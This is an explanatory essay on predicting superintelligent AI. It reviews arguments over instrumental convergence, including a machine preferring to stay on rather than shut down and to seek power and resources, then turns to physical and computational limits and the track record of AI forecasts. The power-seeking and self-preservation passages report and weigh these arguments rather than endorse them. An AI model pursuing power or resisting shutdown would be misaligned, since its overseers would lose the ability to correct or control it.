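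Modest goals could have the same effect. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and keep checking indefinitely if this didn't interfere with its goal. But he doesn't think this makes the machine's behaviour easy to predict. People could expect it to seek resources without knowing how it would get them, just as they can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing how.

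Critics reply that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes the claim that power is useful for most goals from the claim that most intelligent agents will pursue it. Neither claim implies that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors.

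In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the claim mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives every possible world a random score for how much she would like it. Every world has the same expected score, and the scores are independent of one another. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either option in any single choice between two, such as staying switched on or shutting down.

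Gallow finds that when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices, she tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. These biases are fairly mild. In one illustration, she chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the preservation of goals, arguing that abandoning a goal does not in itself make an agent irrational.

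Gallow's result depends heavily on how he draws the scores. A world with a million paperclips and an otherwise identical world with a million and one would get unrelated scores. Few goals that engineers might build into a machine would work this way. An agent that values paperclips will probably score both worlds highly, and could use steel in either. So the result is a good objection to the claim that convergence follows from rationality alone, but a much weaker objection to the claim that real machines will seek resources.

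Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove that most goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example, shutting down leads a machine to one final state, while staying on lets it choose among three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to best serve the machine's goal, staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the machine can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three outside it, the same method implies that 97% of machines would choose Dreamland. One could count the dreams as one state because they are so alike, but then the number of states would no longer be enough to predict the machine's choice, and people would need to know what it values. The forecast about who will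 own land in 2100 had the same problem, because its probabilities depended on how someone divided the possible answers.

A more cautious version of the claim survives these objections. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning it chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards. If an option extends that range in every direction, such an agent will almost certainly take it, whatever its goals.

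Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so which option an agent prefers depends on its goal. An agent that is happy with most outcomes will mainly want the power to prevent a few bad ones, while an agent that cares about only one rare outcome will want the power to make it more likely. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

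The experimental evidence on both sides is weak. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximize their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions, but this may reflect what the game rewarded. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused, giving moral reasons. But a model's answer in a conversation is not very good evidence of what a much more capable system would do if it had the chance.

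### Planning around unknown goals

Someone who knows nothing about the goals of future machines can still reasonably expect them to use energy and computing hardware, because almost any large project needs both. That isn't enough to predict who will own the power stations, or even whether electricity will become more expensive, since the machines may also get better at producing it.

If a system has several goals, people can sometimes rule out choices without knowing how it weighs those goals. Suppose a superintelligence runs a city's hospitals and aims to save lives and money. People may not know how much it would spend to save one more life, but they can expect it to reject a plan that costs more and saves fewer lives than another plan it knows about, unless it has some other goal.

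When equally capable systems have conflicting goals, it is often easier to predict what they will compete for than which will win. If two companies' machines need the same site for a data centre, a neighbour can't tell which will get it. But the neighbour can expect the site to sell for a high price, unless the machines agree to share it or the government decides who gets it.

For most people, the goals of future systems will matter more than exactly how capable they are. Suppose someone relies on a pension from a fund that a superintelligence will manage, and there is a 70% chance that the machine's goals include paying it. If they do, the machine succeeds 99% of the time. If they don't, there is still a 20% chance that the pension gets paid for some other reason. The overall chance of payment is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 75%. Raising the machine's success rate to 99.9% would increase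 this only to 76%, but raising the chance that it has the right goal to 80% would increase it to 83%. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, the pensioner would learn more from finding out who sets the machine's goals, and who can correct them, than from further evidence of its capability.

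## Which limits would still hold?

Some things should be impossible for a superintelligence, however capable it is and whatever its goals are. In his 1998 contribution to Hanson's panel, Nielsen proposed starting with these. Even if people can't predict what future machines will build, they can work out what nobody can build and rule out the futures that require it.

Nielsen was answering the argument that predictions are pointless because new technology will eventually make possible everything the laws of physics allow. He replied that even if technology will do this, people still know rather little about what those laws allow. His method also gets around Vinge's principle, that people can't predict the exact moves of a smarter agent, because no agent can do what the laws of physics forbid.

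The method is only as reliable as the limits it uses. Laws of physics that have survived long testing are the most secure. Theorems about computers come next. No experiment can overturn a proof, but the proof applies to a real machine only if the machine fits its assumptions. Conjectures, which experts believe but nobody has proved, are the least secure, and several failed in 2026.

### Laws of physics

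No signal can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres a second. Mars never comes much closer to Earth than 55 million kilometres, so a question sent there takes at least six minutes to get an answer. When the planets are farthest apart, the wait is about 45 minutes. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would experience the six-minute wait as more than eleven years. Nielsen added that, under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a further reason to doubt that there is a way round the limit.

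Conservation of energy is just as well tested. Lifting a tonne of bricks to the top of a 100-metre tower takes at least 0.27 kilowatt-hours, no matter who designs the crane. But people can easily misapply the law. A heat pump may deliver three kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, which seems to break the law but doesn't, because the other two come from the air outside. The law rules out machines that create energy from nothing, but still allows large gains in efficiency.

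Nielsen's third physical example is the ban on copying unknown quantum states, which two groups of researchers noticed in 1982. A quantum particle can be in a state called 0, in a state called 1, or in a combination of both, written 0 + 1. Suppose a machine copies 0 correctly, giving 00, and copies 1 correctly, giving 11. In quantum mechanics, what a machine does to a combination is the combination of what it does to each part. Leaving out scaling factors, the machine therefore turns 0 + 1 into

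00 + 11.

Two real copies of the combination would be

(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11.

These are different states, so no machine can copy every state it might receive. Ordinary computer files can still be copied, because a machine can read them without disturbing them.

The proof takes a few lines and uses only physics from the 1920s, yet physicists took more than half a century to notice it. They can therefore discover more limits without new experiments.

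The list of limits could also shrink. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out that scientists have tested every theory only within a certain range of conditions and have no good reason to trust it outside that range. Newton's laws, for example, fail near the speed of light. Engineers still use them to build bridges, because any better theory has to give almost the same answers where the old one worked. Any exception a superintelligence finds to a well-tested law will probably be in extreme conditions, such as those near a black hole.

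Limits that hold under ordinary conditions may fail under extreme ones, which engineers can sometimes create on purpose. A chemist in 1890 could have calculated the most energy that burning a kilogram of fuel could release. A kilogram of uranium-235 in a reactor can release hundreds of thousands of times as much. Fission obeys conservation of energy, but a forecast that applied the chemist's limit to all fuels would have been badly wrong. The most general laws, such as conservation of energy, are therefore the safest basis for ruling things out.

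### Theorems about computers

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common jobs computers do. For two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the method taught in school takes about *n*³ operations, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians spent decades lowering the exponent from 3, and many expected that it could eventually reach 2, which would mean that multiplying two tables takes hardly longer than writing them down.

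In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for it. On 24 November, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the company released a 111-page paper with a proof, partly checked by computer, that no method can have a lower exponent. For matrices with a million rows, *n*^2.25 is about 32 times *n*², leaving out constant factors. The gap widens as the matrices grow, and a superintelligence couldn't close it by finding a better method.

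This limit is real but narrow, because it applies only to the number of arithmetic operations. A machine could still do many of them at once, run them on cheaper chips, or find a way to do its job with fewer matrices.

Nielsen chose a different problem to show what computer science could rule out. The Circuit Value problem is to work out the final output of a circuit, given a diagram of its simple logic gates and their inputs. This is easy because the gates can be worked through in order. In Succinct Circuit Value, the diagram is too large to write out, so a short program describes it instead. A description a few hundred symbols long can specify a circuit with more gates than atoms in the observable universe. According to Nielsen, researchers had proved that no classical or quantum computer can solve this problem efficiently.

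The time hierarchy theorem shows that he was right about classical computers. Imagine a program D that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for an exponentially long time, and then gives the opposite answer. Suppose some fast program always gave the same answers as D. On its own text, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no fast program can do what D does. Every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, including D's, can be rewritten as a case of Succinct Circuit Value without becoming much longer. A fast method for Succinct Circuit Value would therefore give a fast version of D, so no such method exists.

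The argument doesn't carry over to quantum computers. D would have to imitate every fast quantum program, and the best known way for an ordinary computer to do this can take exponentially longer, which is more time than the theorem allows D. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow mentions in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that an ordinary computer with a modest amount of memory can solve anything a quantum computer can solve quickly, if it has enough time. To prove Nielsen's quantum claim, it would therefore be enough to show that Succinct Circuit Value needs more memory than that. Whether it does was a famous open question in 1998, so "proved" was too strong. Unless one of the many results of late 2026 has settled the matter, the quantum half of Nielsen's example is a conjecture.

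### Conjectures

Several conjectures about what computers can't do were refuted in October 2026. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to make *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. For a dinner party, one condition might be "serve fish, or serve beans, or don't invite Ann". Trying every combination of 100 choices, at a billion billion combinations a second, would take about 40,000 years.

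In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that every method has this kind of growth, needing at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the hardest cases, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. If *c* were 0.1, ten more choices would double this minimum. Researchers then showed that if the hypothesis is true, many other problems must be hard too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in OpenAI's method is roughly 2 to the power

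*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*).

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation was available by late November.

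Nothing has changed for anyone with a 3-SAT puzzle to solve. The fraction shrinks very slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and leaving out constants, it equals 1 when *n* is 65,536 and reaches one half only when *n* is about 10^77. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 choices and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the solvers engineers already use. It also doesn't speed up every similar problem. The best methods for finding a travelling salesman's shortest route are as slow as before, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT makes it much larger. The other hardness results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, but some of them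 may still be true.

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch reports that three of his four favourite assumptions of this kind turned out to be false and the fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. One of the false assumptions concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Experts thought this needed about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, but Anthropic found a method that takes about *n*^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves around 1% of the steps, if the two methods have equal constant factors. Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that no method can get below *n*^1.5, unless an AI beats that too.

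He also published his reasons, written two years earlier, for believing the assumptions. The main one was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. Fortnow had also expressed some doubt in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), writing that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, though he didn't expect anyone to disprove them soon. In the slides for a talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, the speaker had written that they believed a stronger version of the hypothesis was false, and called this "the minority opinion".

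Failed attempts by people are evidence about what people can do, so they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence much better at mathematics could do.

The most famous open conjecture concerns P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, it is easy to check whether 300 given Facebook users are all friends with one another, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. Most experts think the answer to P versus NP is no. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow agrees and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that people have often solved problems that once looked hopeless. The reader has a point, since Fortnow's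 confidence depends partly on how little progress humans have made.

But the answer might matter less than it seems. Fortnow points out that if all such problems have methods that are fast in theory, these could still be too slow in practice, and if they don't, existing software may still work well on the cases people care about. A person making plans needs to know what machines can do with problems of ordinary size, and theorems about unlimited growth in problem size often don't answer that.

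### A game of pinball

Some limits on foresight would remain even if a superintelligence knew every law of physics and had unlimited computing power. Heninger demonstrates this with a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with a 2-centimetre radius, stand in a triangle with 5-centimetre gaps between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces, and the aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

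Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. The disk is curved, so the ball meets a surface tilted slightly differently from the expected one. If the disk has radius *R*, the difference in tilt is at least *d*/*R*, measured in radians. Bouncing doubles it, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time it has crossed a gap of length *L*, it is off course by at least

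2*L*/*R* × *d*.

With *L* at 5 and *R* at 2, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

If the initial error is the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, it grows to 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces, 1 millimetre after ten and 2.4 centimetres after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can then say whether the ball will hit the next one. A better launcher wouldn't help much, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed and direction less certain in quantum mechanics.

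This behaviour, in which tiny errors grow exponentially, is called chaos. It means that even a huge gain in precision extends a forecast only a little. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, we can predict the ball's path for about three bounces, and with one a million times more accurate, for about twelve. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a similar result for a simple chaotic equation, where a million times more precision extends a useful forecast from 49 seconds to 74. The paper also cites research suggesting that local weather forecasts will never extend past 15 or 16 days, however much data forecasters collect. It concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

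That conclusion doesn't follow, because most things worth predicting don't behave like pinballs, and people may be far from the limits even where limits exist. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes this argument and cites a forecasting contest among humans in which the best entrants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Small advantages can also be decisive, as the 2020 paper itself acknowledges. For example, a machine that foresees share prices five seconds before its competitors can dominate trading.

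A bigger gap in the argument is that a powerful agent may be able to control what it can't predict. Heninger's limit applies to a pinball that nobody touches after the launch. Professional players, Heninger notes, avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it up a ramp that brings it back. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back on course just as accurately. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce and shrink again with the next nudge, so the machine could keep the ball on course indefinitely.

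Similarly, a superintelligence couldn't know a year ahead whether it would rain on a particular wedding, but it could put up a roof. To control events, though, the machine has to keep measuring and correcting, which takes energy, and its corrections have to arrive in time. That is easy with a pinball but might not be with the weather of a whole planet.

### Using the limits

Someone making plans can rely on some of these limits, but each leaves a good deal open:

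| Limit | What a person can rely on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Nobody on Earth will have a live conversation with someone on Mars | Whether anyone will live there |
| Conservation of energy | Every machine will need a source of energy | Who will own the source and what they will charge |
| Ban on copying unknown quantum states | An eavesdropper can't make perfect copies of a message sent in such states | Whether the recipient will keep it secret |
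| Chaos | Nobody can forecast the local weather for a day next year, if they leave the weather alone | Whether somebody will learn to control it |
| Unproved hardness conjectures | Very little | Whether records encrypted today will stay private |

The last row already matters in practice, because most encryption depends on problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved to be. A thief can copy an encrypted medical file today and keep it until someone finds a method fast enough to decrypt it. Caution therefore matters more for a secret that must last fifty years than for one that must last a week.

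The limits also help people turn down offers. If a company in 2050 sells a device that supposedly runs forever without fuel, a customer can refuse it without understanding the device or the mind that designed it. The customer should still check whether the device draws energy from its surroundings, as a heat pump does to deliver more heat than the electricity it uses.

Physical limits are almost no help in predicting how people will live. The same laws of physics hold in North Korea and South Korea, so someone who knew only those laws couldn't tell which country was richer or which held free elections. Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had found were arguably not very interesting. Economic limits, such as the supply of land or the fact that only one person can come first, affect daily life more directly.

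History may also be sensitive to small accidents, much as the pinball is. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If each had an even chance of being male, the odds against all three being male were seven to one. A superintelligence in 1880 that knew every physical law could have ruled out perpetual motion for the next century, but not the Second World War.

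## How well have people foreseen large technological change?

Physics rules out some futures but leaves most open, so people who want to know more have to rely on forecasts. In one of the best known, Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making promises about the next thirty years for thirty years.

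So far, Vinge has been right only about the easier half of his prediction, that the Singularity wouldn't happen before 2005. His dates depended on hardware, and experts at the time disagreed enormously about how much computing power a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop he describes, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

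Good did worse, since in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this among many similar failures. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did become champion, but it took 39 years, so they were wrong only about the date. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site collects only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so we can't tell from it how often such forecasters are right.

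### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 (86%) entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, asked volunteers to mark Kurzweil's predictions instead. They judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for a ten-year forecast. For 2019, he split Kurzweil's text into 105 statements and collected marks from 34 volunteers. More than half of those marks were an unqualified "false".

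The gap between 86% and about half comes partly from how strictly markers judge the predictions. If Kurzweil predicts a device and a few companies sell one that hardly anybody buys, only a generous marker would call the prediction correct. Other predictions were clearly wrong, such as that people would create most text by speaking to computers by 2009 and that keyboards would be rare by 2019.

Some of the predictions for 2019 now look early rather than wrong. Kurzweil wrote that people would be beginning to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers. Such relationships are ordinary in 2026, though the claim was a stretch for 2019. His best-known date, 2029, is still ahead. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in a strict version of Turing's conversation test by then.

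### Studies of past forecasts

A single forecaster may be lucky or unlucky, so several researchers have studied larger collections of predictions. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no sign that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, which is a popular joke about the field.

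A spreadsheet error led Armstrong and Sotala to also report that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Many people have repeated this result as proof that experts know nothing about the matter. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found the error: the two men had taken a column to show whether each person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. Both accepted the correction. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column.

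Luke Muehlhauser, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in 2019 how accurate forecasts of ten years or more are. He concluded that we can't learn much from past exercises. Most forecasters wrote too vaguely to be scored and gave no probabilities. Their forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple rival method either, so even a correct forecast might have been an easy one. He found that nobody has properly tested long-range forecasting, not that it fails.

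In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, and their list was precise enough to check. A panel convened by Richard Albright in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed this higher rate to long, steady trends in the underlying technology, such as the falling cost of computation.

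In 2022, two writers reached opposite conclusions about how accurate past futurists had been. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a scoring of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the most famous science-fiction writers of their generation. Asimov did well, Heinlein did badly and Clarke came in between. Karnofsky called the record "fine". The programmer Dan Luu examined a group of mostly professional futurists and found that their predictions were nearly always wrong. He scored Kurzweil's as about 7% accurate.

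Karnofsky and Luu differ partly because they scored different forecasters, and partly because Luu thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was far too generous. For example, a writer in 1970 might have predicted that computers would transform schools by 2000. Most schools had computers by then, but a pupil from 1970 would still have recognized the lessons, so whether the prediction counts as correct depends on the scorer. They also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether the record was bad enough to make long-range forecasting pointless, and a moderate score is enough to suggest it was not. Luu wanted to know which methods work, and he thought the futurists' habit of extending trends far into the future without detailed knowledge of the subject did not work. A reader could accept both answers.

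### A tournament with probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided many of these problems by asking for probabilities on precise questions. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers.

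Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
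| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single surprise would prove little. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about 32,000 to 1 against all four happening, and the experts' about 500 to 1. Even allowing for the connection, the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four, because that was their figure for the least likely one.

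The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected. So the forecasters had no general bias against new technology.

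Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it didn't beat the rule that extends the trend either. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

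All the correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run dangers to humanity were close to zero. The results for 2025 are therefore little help in deciding whom to trust about 2060.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which machines take over coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group has since graded its own scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. If a measure takes nine months to make the progress it makes in six months of the scenario, its pace is 67%.

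The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. AI models improved more slowly than predicted on a test of software repairs, while OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster. The overall figure rises to 75% or more if each of the 15 predictions is counted separately, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

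By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of that rise may have come from dropping some older predictions from the calculation. The group acknowledged that its predictions about politics and public opinion had done worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened. The group's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which had hardly changed in the survey used to measure it.

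In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as undecided or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away.

Progress at 70–90% of the predicted speed is a remarkably good result for a scenario, and much better than most experts managed over the same period. But the predictions graded so far all come from the part in which humans still run the research, because the dates for the part in which machines take over haven't arrived yet.

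### Forecasts in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. Panelists considered a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert's date for it was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

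The "if so" matters because the typical expert's estimates, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assume that it happens this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057.

The panel's short-range forecasts looked too low even before the survey closed. Experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

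Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a feat of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium problem, a result to which Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

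Todd also describes his own mistake of treating a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%. If the underlying trend is a doubling, the next step is a rise from 10% to 20%. People who agree that a trend will continue can still make very different forecasts if they extrapolate it on different scales.

Anthropic's staff expect much more of AI by 2030 than the US public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff, and 39% of US adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then. Over half of those staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees took part in August. When the researchers put the answers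 into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's answers implied 17.1%.

The staff see models that nobody else does, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also chose to work at an AI company, and many have a financial interest in its success. We can't tell from the survey how much each of these affects their answers.

In November several forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier, mostly because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. Each also puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar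 work will arrive before 2028 somewhere between 35% and 65%. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. For one of their new estimates, they kept that model and discarded every run that didn't match the acceleration. The remaining runs have a median date of February 2027. This calculation is legitimate, but it relies on a small share of the runs from a model that has just failed a test, and they say they couldn't settle why it failed. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

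Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had long predicted a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems might take control within six to twelve months. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, published by the military news outlet Defense One, reports that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027. These forecasts are not independent, since many of the forecasters were responding to the same report. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected course of events.

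The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. A machine could take over AI research while still being a poor lawyer or too expensive to replace one. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But AI that automates all white-collar work is close to what the panel had in mind, and a 35–65% chance before 2028 is hard to reconcile with about 20% by 2039, so the two groups also disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

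### How a probability spreads out

Reasonable people can disagree this much without any of them making an obvious mistake. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided the question into three steps: people build a computer of at least human intelligence within a hundred years, such computers quickly improve themselves until they far exceed us, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. The probability of the Singularity, in his sense, is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the second.

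Nielsen asked how high or low a value somebody could give without claiming to know more about minds and computers than anyone did. He had in mind a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He did not argue for particular values.

| Step | Extreme sceptic | Moderate sceptic | Moderate enthusiast | Extreme enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
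| Human-level computers within a century | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rapid self-improvement follows | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The world becomes unrecognizable | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.2% | 1.2% | 51% | 73% |

The two moderates' estimates differ by a factor of four or less at each step, but by a factor of more than forty at the end. Even if both became certain of human-level computers, their final estimates would still be 6% and 64%.

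The low figures also depend on the number of steps. Adding a fourth step with a probability of 0.2 cuts the answer to a fifth, and with enough steps almost anything looks impossible. Nielsen's ranges are his own judgement, and someone else might choose different ones. He concluded only that dismissing the Singularity outright requires a strong argument against at least one step, and that few of the people who laughed at the idea had one.

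### Which claims succeed

A survey of 421 people, taken around the start of 2025, allows a direct comparison between types of claim, because the same people forecast all of them for the same date. They were mostly fairly junior people in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

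| At the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on small software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
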